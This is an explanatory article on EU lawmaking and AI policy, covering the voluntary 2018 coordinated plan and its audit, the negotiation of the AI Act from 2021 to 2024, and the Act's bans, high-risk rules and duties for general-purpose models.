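# The EU's search for a common AI policy, and why its earlier AI laws had limited effect

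## How the EU makes rules for 27 countries

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 countries, with about 452 million people, that make some of their laws together. Their common work on artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2018, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, introduced a voluntary plan for the national governments. A binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), came into force in August 2024, with its rules applying in stages. In 2026 the heads of government began their own talks about a common AI policy. How far each effort could go depended on how decision-making powers are divided within the EU.

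### Who proposes, who adopts, who enforces

The Commission drafts nearly every EU law, because Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union generally allows the Council of the EU and the European Parliament to adopt laws only on its proposal. The article also bars commissioners from taking instructions from any government. The Council and Parliament must both approve the same text. The Council has one minister from each country, and its presidency passes to another country every six months. Voters elect the Parliament's 720 members for five years.

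The European Council has a similar name to the Council of the EU but is a separate body. It consists of the heads of state or government, its own president and the president of the Commission. It sets the EU's political direction, normally by consensus, but Article 15 of the treaty bars it from legislating. So when the 27 leaders agree on an AI policy, the Commission still has to turn it into a proposal, and ministers and Parliament have to pass it.

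Enforcement is more scattered. The Commission oversees how countries apply EU law, under the control of the Court of Justice, but national governments must carry it out, and national authorities do most of the daily work. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities likewise check AI systems and can order corrections or fines. The one large exception is general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, which the Commission's AI Office supervises.

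### Regulation, directive, plan

How an EU law takes effect in each country depends largely on the form the Commission picks. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012) defines these forms. A regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every country, so no national parliament has to vote on it. A directive binds governments to a result but lets them choose the form and methods. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law service, gives the example of the working time directive, which sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on weekly hours. Each country then writes its own law to meet those requirements, which produces 27 national versions, some of which may arrive late.

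A coordinated plan records what the Commission and the governments intend to do, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. Such a plan is not on the Article 288 list. The nearest entries are recommendations and opinions, which are not binding.

The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest of these forms, so it applies directly in every member state from the date it sets. But each country still needs an authority to receive complaints, inspect products and impose fines, and appointing one usually takes a national decision, often a national law.

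### The path of a proposal

Most EU laws, including the AI Act, go through the ordinary legislative procedure, which begins with a proposal from the Commission. Ministers, members of Parliament or a million citizens by petition can ask for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to write one and must explain its decision. It sends the proposal to the Council and Parliament, and to the national parliaments, which can object that their countries could handle the matter well enough alone.

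In the Council, a working party of officials from the 27 governments goes through the technical details of a proposal. Issues that are too political or that the officials cannot settle go to Coreper, the committee of the countries' ambassadors to the EU. Ministers may then adopt a "general approach", a political position that gives Parliament an early view of where the governments stand. This does not replace the Council's formal position, as the Council notes in *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

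In parallel, a committee in Parliament takes the file and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's version and then speaks for it. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file. The committee's report normally becomes the mandate for negotiation. One-tenth of all members can force a vote of the full Parliament on whether to open talks, but this has been a weak check. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing for Parliament, reports that members challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates at first reading between 2019 and 2024, and that every challenge failed.

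The next step is the trilogue, a closed negotiation among the three institutions. The treaties do not mention it; it developed informally in the 1990s. The country holding the presidency negotiates for the Council, the rapporteur leads for Parliament, and the Commission takes part. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise, which they fill in as talks go on. Staff handle technical points between the political meetings. According to Del Monte, negotiators held 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019 to 2024 term. Parliament and Council completed 415 files in those years, 118 of them without a trilogue. The rest took just over three meetings each on average, and difficult files took many more.

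Once the negotiators have a deal, each institution still has to approve it formally. Members of Parliament can propose amendments at that point, but any that pass reopen the talks with the Council, which is a strong reason not to propose them. This is also why Parliament and Council adopted 86% of files in that term "at first reading", which mostly means that the bargaining took place before the formal vote, not that agreement was quick.

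Publication in the EU's Official Journal is the last step, and a law can enter into force well before anyone has to obey it. For example, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which updated the population figures for voting, entered into force on publication on 27 November 2025 but applied from 1 January 2026. Some of the AI Act's rules apply years after it entered into force, and that delay itself became a political issue.

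### Where a proposal can stop

Parliament and the Council face deadlines only if they fail to agree at first reading. At second reading each has three months, extendable by one month, and Parliament needs an absolute majority of 361 members to amend or reject the Council's position. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee tries to produce a joint text. No proposal reached this stage in the 2019 to 2024 term.

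Neither institution faces a time limit at first reading, as the European Parliament notes in *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. A proposal can therefore fail without anyone voting against it. The working party may stop putting it on the agenda, or the committee may never finish its report, while the proposal remains formally pending. Files that closed at first reading between 2019 and 2024 took 17 months on average, and those that went to second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). These averages cover only completed files, so they leave out stalled proposals. Proposals can also remain pending after an election. In November 2024, some months after a new Parliament took office, its president sent the Council a letter, *Unfinished business* (2024), listing files on which Parliament had yet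 to adopt a first-reading position.

The Commission can also end work on a proposed law by withdrawing the proposal. In May 2013 it withdrew one on emergency loans to countries outside the EU, and the governments contested how far that power goes. The Commission had wanted to approve each loan itself, but Parliament and the Council were about to agree to keep those decisions for themselves, with a full legislative procedure each time. The Court of Justice of the EU sided with the Commission in *Council v Commission* (2015). It held that the Commission may change or withdraw a proposal as long as the Council has not acted, and that it could do so here because the planned amendment would have defeated the proposal's purpose. The court also held that the Commission must give reasons that it can support if challenged, must take the other institutions' concerns into account, and has no general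 veto over laws it dislikes.

A second rule from the same judgment helps explain the Commission's influence in a trilogue. The Council can amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only if all 27 governments agree. If the Commission accepts the compromise and changes its proposal, a qualified majority is enough.

Most withdrawals are less dramatic than the 2013 one and concern proposals that had already stalled. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026* listed 25 proposals for withdrawal and 111 as pending. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) reported 18 more withdrawals for the following year, which the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) attributes to a lack of "sufficient support" in Parliament and the Council. One of them is a reform of energy taxation that had been stuck since 2021, according to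 Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026). Tax proposals are hard to pass because every government in the Council must agree, a requirement that does not apply to AI law.

### Counting votes in the Council

Under the ordinary procedure, the Council decides by qualified majority. At least 55% of the countries, or 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and they must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A blocking minority must include at least four countries, so if only three object, the law passes however large they are, as the Council of the EU explains in *Qualified majority*.

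For example, in 2026 Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%. Together they have 46.84%, far more than the 35% whose opposition would normally block a law. If these three vote no and every other country votes yes, the law still passes, with the support of 24 countries that have only 53.16% of the population. If Malta, with 0.13%, also votes no, the law fails.

| Voting against | Countries in favour | Population in favour | Result |
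|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53.16% | Passes: only three object |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53.03% | Fails: under 65% of population |
| Germany, France, Malta, Luxembourg | 23 | 66.07% | Passes |
| The 13 smallest countries | 14 | 90.43% | Fails: one country short of 15 |

The last row shows how the rules protect small countries. Thirteen of them, with less than a tenth of the population between them, can block a law by head count alone. Neither extreme is common in practice, but every presidency has to count the likely votes before it goes into a trilogue, because four governments can block a deal if their combined populations are large enough. On AI, the largest economies therefore have great influence over a text but still need at least one partner to block it.

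### Which powers over AI are European

The EU can act only where its member countries have given it power by treaty. *Part One Principles*, the opening of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, sorts those powers by subject. The important one for AI is the internal market, where the EU and its members share the power to legislate and a country may do so only as far as the EU has not. The AI Act rests mainly on this power, so it is largely a law about the conditions under which companies may sell and use AI systems across a single market.

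The EU's other powers are weaker. In research, it can run its own programmes but cannot stop countries from running theirs. In industry and education, it can only support and coordinate what governments do, and cannot pass binding acts that harmonise national laws. National security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union.

The EU can set requirements that a program for ranking job applicants must meet before a company sells it in any of the 27 countries. It cannot oblige those countries to teach schoolchildren how such programs work or to spend more of their own budgets on developing better ones, and it has no say over a similar tool used by an intelligence service. Most public spending on AI also comes from national budgets.

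The Commission therefore needs national officials for more than their ministers' votes. They know what their industries and agencies are doing, run most of the enforcement, and hold powers the EU lacks over schools, public investment and much of research. Where the EU cannot legislate, the Commission can only persuade them to pursue similar policies.

### Where national officials meet

They do this in several settings, which are easy to confuse because the same ministry may send people to all of them. The settings differ in whom those people represent and what their meetings can produce.

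Delegates in the Council's working parties represent their national governments. The Council of the EU has around 150 of these specialised groups and committees, according to its *Search the list of Council preparatory bodies*. Their work goes to the ambassadors in Coreper and then to ministers for a vote. The Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society handles AI. Its agenda for 21 November 2023 listed the AI Act for a "preparatory discussion ahead of the trilogue" (Council of the EU, *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda*, 2023).

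The Commission convenes expert groups to help it prepare proposals or see laws put into practice. EUbusiness reports that their members can be national officials, companies, trade unions, academics or people who represent no organisation. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that its register held around 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups, none of which takes binding decisions. The Commission can therefore choose not to follow their advice.

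A board created by a law, such as the AI Board, has features of both a working party and a Commission expert group. The AI Board has one representative from each country. Its members come from governments, as in a working party, but their job is to advise and to coordinate how countries apply an existing law, and they do not vote on new ones. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission grouped advisory bodies of this kind with its own expert groups where their role is much the same. The Commission can close its own expert groups, but a board written into a regulation lasts until Parliament and the Council change the regulation.

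Work passes back and forth between these bodies. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2024) for September 2024 lists a Commission briefing to the telecommunications working party on an AI Board meeting held two days before. A year later, the chair of the AI Board, the AI Office and Denmark's standards organisation were due to report to the working party on how the AI Act was going, followed by an exchange of views among the governments.

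## 2018 to 2021: a voluntary plan among governments

In its first attempt at a common AI policy, the Commission did not use its lawmaking powers. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the European Council said in October 2017 that the EU needed a sense of urgency about trends such as AI, and invited the Commission to propose a European approach. The Commission responded with a strategy and then a plan, which it wrote with national officials.

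### The declaration of April 2018

On 10 April 2018, Norway and 24 of the EU's then 28 member states, including the United Kingdom, signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. The other four, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania, had joined by December.

The signatories promised little that anyone could check later. Of their 14 specific commitments, four begin with "exchange" (views or best practices) and four with "contribute to". Their only commitment on money was to "consider" making AI a priority for research funding. They set no dates or amounts, and they agreed to assess progress regularly but named nobody to do it.

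AI also had no fixed place in national governments yet. The declaration's signatories included Slovenia's deputy prime minister, a Bulgarian deputy education minister, a representative of Latvia's environment ministry, and the deputy ambassadors of Italy and Austria in Brussels. The press hardly noticed the signing, because Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was testifying to the US Senate on the same day. The legal scholar Christian Djeffal, in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), called the declaration an informal agreement but thought it might matter far more in the long run than the Facebook scandal.

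Two weeks later the Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). It aimed to increase public and private investment, prepare for changes in work and society, and provide an ethical and legal framework. The Commission proposed to draw up a coordinated plan with the governments by the end of the year, and the European Council endorsed the idea in June.

### Who wrote the plan, and what governments promised

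The national officials who worked on the plan belonged to the Member States' Group on Digitising European Industry and Artificial Intelligence. They met the Commission several times between June and November 2018, together with officials from Norway and Switzerland, and ministers discussed the subject in the Council. The Commission published the plan on 7 December as an annex to a short communication, *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

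The same group was to steer the work afterwards. According to the annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it would meet at least twice a year, and a smaller "Sherpa Group" of officials would help with technical matters. The Commission and the governments also agreed to review the plan every year.

The plan mainly asked each government to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels and implementation measures, and to share it with the others. A government could instead add AI to a broader strategy, such as one on digitalisation. The plan said governments "are encouraged" to do this, and each could decide the form, contents and governance of its strategy. Of the plan's 60 measures, 43 were for the Commission and only 17 for the governments.

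Investment was the other main promise. The Commission cited estimates that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It wanted public and private investment in the EU to reach €20 billion over 2018 to 2020, then rise gradually to €20 billion a year over the following decade, including about €7 billion a year of public money. The Commission raised AI spending from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, by 70% to €1.5 billion over the three years. It estimated that the three-year total would pass €20 billion if governments and companies made a similar effort.

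The €20 billion target was set for the EU as a whole and never divided among governments, so no government had a national target to meet. A government that published no strategy broke no law and lost no money. The only pressure on it was the prospect of looking bad in the annual review.

A few parts of the plan were firmer. For example, 19 member states had already committed to give researchers access to at least one million sequenced genomes by 2022, and the Commission offered money to help link the national databases. These governments also had a practical reason to cooperate, because one large collection of genomes is much more useful for research than several small ones.

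### The outside experts and their guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI was separate from the group of national officials. The Commission set it up in June 2018 to draft ethics guidelines and recommend policies on investment and regulation. Its members, whom the Commission chose from universities, companies and civil society, did not represent governments.

The experts published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after a public consultation, and more detailed specifications in July 2020. They set out seven requirements for AI systems:

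- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Nobody had to follow the guidelines, not even the Commission when it awarded its own research grants. No institution checked that countries applied them in the same way.

The guidelines were not legally binding, but they influenced later law. Recital 27 of the AI Act, part of the law's introductory text, cites them and lists all seven principles. The Act made several of the principles binding for high-risk systems, whose makers must provide for human oversight, manage their data properly, give users enough information and make the systems robust. Societal and environmental well-being, by contrast, appears mainly in the Act's provisions on voluntary codes of conduct.

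The governments took up less of the experts' other advice. In June 2019 the group recommended a strategy for member states to coordinate their enforcement of the existing rules on AI. The Commission repeated the idea in 2021 but did not carry it out. Some narrower joint work did take place, such as a 2023 investigation of ChatGPT by consumer protection authorities.

### The 2021 revision

The Commission and the governments had meant to update the plan every year, but the first new edition came in April 2021, in the same package as the proposal for the AI Act. The new plan aimed to create good conditions for developing and using AI, bring research from the laboratory to the market, ensure that AI works for people, and build leadership in sectors where AI could have a large effect. The Commission named seven such sectors, including health, agriculture and the public sector.

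Governments were again asked, on a voluntary basis, to update their strategies, report progress to the Commission, use EU funds for AI, and copy measures that had worked elsewhere. They had more money to use by then, because the EU's pandemic recovery fund made €134 billion available for digital projects of all kinds. The Commission planned to spend €1 billion a year on AI from two EU programmes, and it kept the 2018 investment target.

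### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) is the fullest outside assessment of the two plans. The court checks how the EU spends its money, so it audited the Commission and not the governments. It examined coordination from 2018 to 2023 and research spending from 2014 to 2022. It also surveyed the 27 national authorities in charge of AI policy, 20 of which replied, and interviewed three of them. It did not assess the text of the AI Act.

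The auditors concluded that the Commission's coordination with member states had "limited effects". The group of national officials was the only body coordinating the plans, but it had no comprehensive high-level mandate or terms of reference, and the Council did not follow up its work. Between 2018 and 2022 the group hardly discussed research priorities, although research received the largest share of public support, and it did not coordinate with another Commission expert group working on digital research. The auditors contrasted this with the United States, which set up a permanent committee in 2018 to align research across federal agencies. That comparison is a little unfair, since those agencies belong to one government.

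The monitoring failures are harder to excuse, because monitoring did not depend on the governments' goodwill. Neither the Commission nor the expert group carried out the promised annual reviews. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, which covered only some of its own actions and none of the governments'. Between 2020 and 2022, its research service published three comparisons of national strategies. These showed, for instance, that some national priorities did not match the EU's seven sectors, but nobody followed this up, and the Commission then stopped the comparisons.

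The auditors found that the EU had exceeded its €20 billion investment target for 2018 to 2020, but its investment gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period. The Commission had no documented analysis to justify the target, had not said how to measure it, and did not revise it in 2021.

Later figures show that the target meant little. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, worked with the Commission on a new estimate of AI investment. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* puts the EU total for 2023 at about €257 billion, nearly 13 times the annual target. Skills, data and equipment make up 78% of that. Research and development account for 13%, or about €33 billion, which would be enough to meet the target alone. The estimate and the target very likely measure different things, but the plan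 does not define the target clearly enough to confirm this.

The auditors and the Commission also disagreed about the EU's own spending. The auditors counted €1.4 billion in 2018 to 2020, close to the target, and another €1.4 billion in 2021 and 2022, which was €0.6 billion short. They blamed the shortfall on the late start of new EU programmes. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) put the figure for 2021 and 2022 at more than €3 billion. The auditors had counted signed grants whose titles contained terms such as "machine learning", which would miss projects that use AI without naming it. The Commission counted money offered in calls for proposals, some of which researchers had not yet received, and included uses of AI across all research fields. The real figure is probably between the two.

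Support for companies was slow to arrive. The Commission planned to spend up to €1.5 billion on facilities where firms can test AI products, and had committed €110.8 million to four of them by the time of the audit. The auditors sampled 20 companies that had received money from a fund for AI and blockchain. About half were based outside the EU, and 60% showed no breakthrough in AI. The Commission replied that building such an "ecosystem" takes time and that the test facilities were fully operational by March 2024. It did not respond to the findings about the sampled companies.

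The Commission accepted some of the recommendations, agreeing that the 2018 target was out of date and promising a new one and regular monitoring with the OECD's help. But it refused to agree on an investment target for each country, arguing that national targets would fragment investment and lead governments to duplicate popular work, such as generative AI. This is not very convincing, because a government with a national target could still choose which fields to fund. The auditors noted that the EU already links national contributions to common goals on climate, though that system rests on binding law.

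The Commission also refused to label AI spending across the whole EU budget or to set AI-specific indicators, because of the extra paperwork. In November 2024 the governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, agreed that measurable targets were necessary, as long as they added no burden for member states or recipients of the money. A year later the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reported that budgets were still hard to track and compare without the labels.

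### Which countries had strategies, and when

The national strategies are the best evidence in the plan's favour. In its reply, the Commission called the plan an evident success because 23 countries had adopted a strategy, though some did so late. The auditors also credited the plans with prompting countries to adopt and update strategies. The most recent count comes from the OECD's 2024 survey of all 27 governments for the Commission.

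| Date | Countries with a strategy | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 5 of 28: Finland, France, Germany, Sweden, UK | European Commission |
| June 2019 (the deadline) | 10 of 28: the first five, Czechia, Denmark, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal | European Court of Auditors |
| Mid-2023 | 23 of 27: all but Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece, Romania | European Court of Auditors |
| December 2024 | 24 of 27: all but Croatia, Greece, Slovakia | OECD |

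The last two rows conflict, since Slovakia has a strategy in one but not in the other. The people counting may have used different definitions, which is easy to do when each government decides what a strategy looks like. Slovakia was already writing a strategy in 2018.

It is also hard to say how many of these strategies the plan caused. When the Commission published it, five countries had a strategy and 12 more were writing one. Because the United States and China had adopted AI plans before the EU did, many governments would probably have written a strategy anyway. The plan may have mattered most for the governments that started late, but nobody has tested this.

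Having a strategy also did not necessarily mean that a country was pursuing a common policy. In the OECD's survey, 21 governments said they had taken the EU plan into account in at least some parts of their strategies. Only 12 had a dedicated budget, and fewer than half used well-defined indicators to track progress. The OECD concluded that national AI policies remained "largely driven by domestic agendas", with little structured cooperation across borders. The exceptions it named were cloud computing, supercomputers and health projects, including the genome project. In these areas countries gain directly from sharing data or expensive machines. Officials also told the OECD that they valued the plan's general goals but wanted more practical guidance on reaching them. The European Commission (2026) now uses the OECD's review as a baseline for aligning national plans in the AI Board.

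### Why the Commission began with a voluntary plan

A voluntary plan was still a reasonable way to start. In 2018 the Commission mostly wanted more research, more investment and better training, which the EU could not order governments to provide.

A voluntary plan was also quicker to agree than a law. Governments went from a declaration to a plan in eight months, about half the time an average EU law takes to pass at first reading. It was not yet clear what a law should contain. In 2018 the Commission was still assessing whether existing rules on product safety and liability covered AI, and its outside experts had not yet published their guidelines.

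The plan's weak point was how the Commission and the governments ran it. If voluntary coordination works at all, it works because governments can see who is falling behind. That requires comparable figures and regular reviews, both of which the Commission could have published without new powers. Governments had little reason to press for either, since the results might have embarrassed them.

In April 2021 the Commission kept investment, research and skills in the revised voluntary plan, but proposed a binding law, the AI Act, for the safety of AI products.

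## 2021 to 2024: the governments agree on a binding AI law

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the law came into force on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the negotiators added rules for a kind of AI that the proposal had not covered.

### Why the Commission moved to a law

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in 2019, had promised AI legislation in her programme. In February 2020 the Commission set out its options in a white paper and asked for comments. It received 1,215. Other institutions wanted a law too. In October 2020 the heads of government asked for a clear decision on which AI applications were high-risk, and Parliament sent the Commission a draft regulation on the ethics of AI.

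The Commission chose a regulation mainly to protect the single market. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, some governments were already considering national rules on AI. A company might then have had to meet different requirements in each country for the same program. Neither the voluntary plan nor a directive would have prevented this. A regulation would make the definition of AI, the bans and the list of high-risk uses the same throughout the EU.

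In its full impact assessment, the European Commission also cited cases of harm. One was SyRI, a Dutch system for spotting likely welfare fraud, which a court had found opaque and unduly intrusive into private life. Another was a tool in Amsterdam that had used postal codes, which often indicate ethnic origin, to estimate which children would commit crimes. Discrimination law already applied to such systems, but people rarely complain about a system they do not know exists.

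The Commission compared five designs: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk systems only, the same rules with voluntary codes for other systems, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) records that industry and public authorities agreed with limiting binding rules to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €100–500 million in total by 2025, and that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the law. Its internal quality-control board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021, a month before the Commission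 proposed the law.

### Bans, high-risk uses and labels

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, not the technology behind them. For example, face recognition software is high-risk if it picks a face out of a crowd, but not if it only confirms that a customer is who they claim to be. Police may not use it to pick out faces live in a public place, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped person. The Act adds no new duties for most AI systems, such as spam filters and video games.

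The original text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *EU AI Act* (2024), banned eight practices. One is inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer cannot use cameras that scan workers' faces for boredom. (The AI omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, added a ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.) A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

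A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

A program that filters job applications is on the list. Before selling it, the maker must look for risks and reduce them, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The maker then checks compliance itself, signs a declaration that the program complies, adds the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules), and registers the program in a public database. Only some biometric systems and certain regulated products need an outside inspector. Fines for breaking these rules can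 reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption, but one that scores applicants almost certainly would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The maker decides whether its system qualifies, but must document the reasons and register the system.

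Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. A company that publishes a realistic AI-generated video of a real person must disclose that the video is artificial.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, nor to AI developed purely for research.

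### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

Makers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties that apply whatever their customers use the models for. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a policy for respecting copyright. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Makers of models with openly available weights and a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the models pose a systemic risk.

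A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models, whose reach or possible harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights is large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. Makers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

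A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold.

Computation is a practical criterion because a company can calculate it before training ends, whereas it can test what the model can do only afterwards. But it is a rough measure. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and more companies pass a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the July 2026 version of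 the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

To enforce these rules, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The governments' text of December 2022

The governments initially had doubts about the proposal's reach. Officials from 17 of them sent written comments in autumn 2021, which the Council of the EU collected in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). One complaint was that it was unclear how the proposal would fit with existing policies on employment and policing, or how it divided powers between the EU and its member states.

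The governments agreed a common position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the position narrowed the definition of AI to exclude simpler software, made many of the high-risk requirements easier to meet, and added the exemption for listed systems that pose little risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), called it broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal. It was stricter in some places, though. The Commission had wanted to ban governments from social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, and the Council extended that ban to companies.

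The governments also protected their own police and security services by explicitly excluding national security, defence and the military from the law's scope and spelling out when police could use live face recognition. France, Finland, Czechia and Denmark had told the Commission in 2020 that police use of it might be justified for important security reasons. At the time, France was also preparing a legal framework for it, and Germany had put on hold a plan to install face recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

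The governments mostly put off the decision on general-purpose AI, which had gained a new example six days earlier with the release of ChatGPT. They agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply when companies build such AI into high-risk systems, but left the Commission to specify how in a later act, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

### Parliament's text of June 2023

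Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, had a text ready the following spring. Two committees approved it in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it unchanged on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

Most of Parliament's changes went in the opposite direction from the Council's. Parliament wanted a complete ban on live face recognition in public places, and wanted police to search recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. The Benton Institute's *European Parliament takes steps towards regulation of artificial intelligence* lists the other bans, which included emotion recognition by police and border guards and systems that predict crime from profiling, location or past offences. Parliament also expanded the high-risk list to include systems that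 influence voters.

Parliament's text also covered general-purpose AI instead of leaving it for later. It contained specific safety and transparency rules for foundation models, the term then common for large models that others build on (K&L Gates, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Makers of systems like ChatGPT would have to disclose that content was AI-generated.

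### The French, German and Italian paper of November 2023

Near the end of the trilogue, three governments tried to take foundation models out of the binding part of the law. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) describes a joint paper in which they opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, which a governance body could check. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce some later if companies broke the code.

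They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the model itself. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted "to play in the top AI league". The paper was consistent with the Act's original design, which the Commission had built around uses. But the maker of a general model does not know all the uses its customers will find, and a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot easily test it or correct its training data. If the law put duties only on the application, the small company would carry most of the burden. The three governments' model cards would have helped only a little, since they would have given the small company information but no way to fix the model.

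Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused the governments of France, Germany and Italy of giving in to the technology industry's claims that regulation would curb innovation, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). But the three governments needed only one more country to block the law.

### The deal of December 2023

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, with Spain negotiating for the Council. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, describes the compromise as difficult, with disagreements ranging from the Act's scope to its enforcement. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it in May. The Official Journal published it on 12 July.

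| Issue | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with clearer exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions that need prior authorisation and a national law |
| Emotion recognition | Allowed, with duties | Allowed, with a stronger duty to inform people | Banned for police, borders, work and education | Banned for work and education only |
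| High-risk list | Listed uses | Listed uses, minus those with little risk | Longer list | Listed uses, minus those with little risk |
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules | Rules to follow in a later act | Specific binding rules | Binding rules, with details in codes of practice |

The governments got most of what they wanted on policing. Under the final Act, each government decides whether its police may use live face recognition within the permitted exceptions, so the rules can differ across the 27 countries. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Parliament kept part of its ban on crime prediction, which covers only systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits.

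On general-purpose models, Parliament won the main point, because the duties are in the law and carry fines. But the result also resembles the November paper. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, the documentation duties cover much of what model cards would have contained, and the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. Most models have lighter duties, and the stricter ones apply only above a threshold, which also limited the number of companies affected. The Council negotiates as one body, so the final text does not show which government asked for which clause, but the paper probably made some difference.

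### What the Act left for later

The high-risk requirements are broad. For example, a hiring program must have "appropriate" data and accuracy, but the law does not set an acceptable error rate. Four kinds of decision were still open when the law passed.

The first was the technical detail, which the Act leaves to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write these, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Standards are voluntary, but a company without one still has to work out for itself how to meet the law and defend that choice to an inspector. If a standard is missing, the makers of some biometric systems also have to use an outside inspector instead of checking their own products. If the organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own specifications.

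The Commission also had to publish guidelines on the bans, the definition of AI, the transparency duties and the high-risk category. It had until 2 February 2026 to produce examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

The Act left the details of the duties for general-purpose models to codes of practice, which were due by 2 May 2025. The AI Office could invite the companies that would have to follow the codes to help write them. If no adequate code existed by August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules.

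The Act required each government to name at least one market surveillance authority and one authority to approve outside inspectors, give them enough money and qualified staff, and set its own rules on penalties. The authorities had to be independent, but they could be new or existing agencies.

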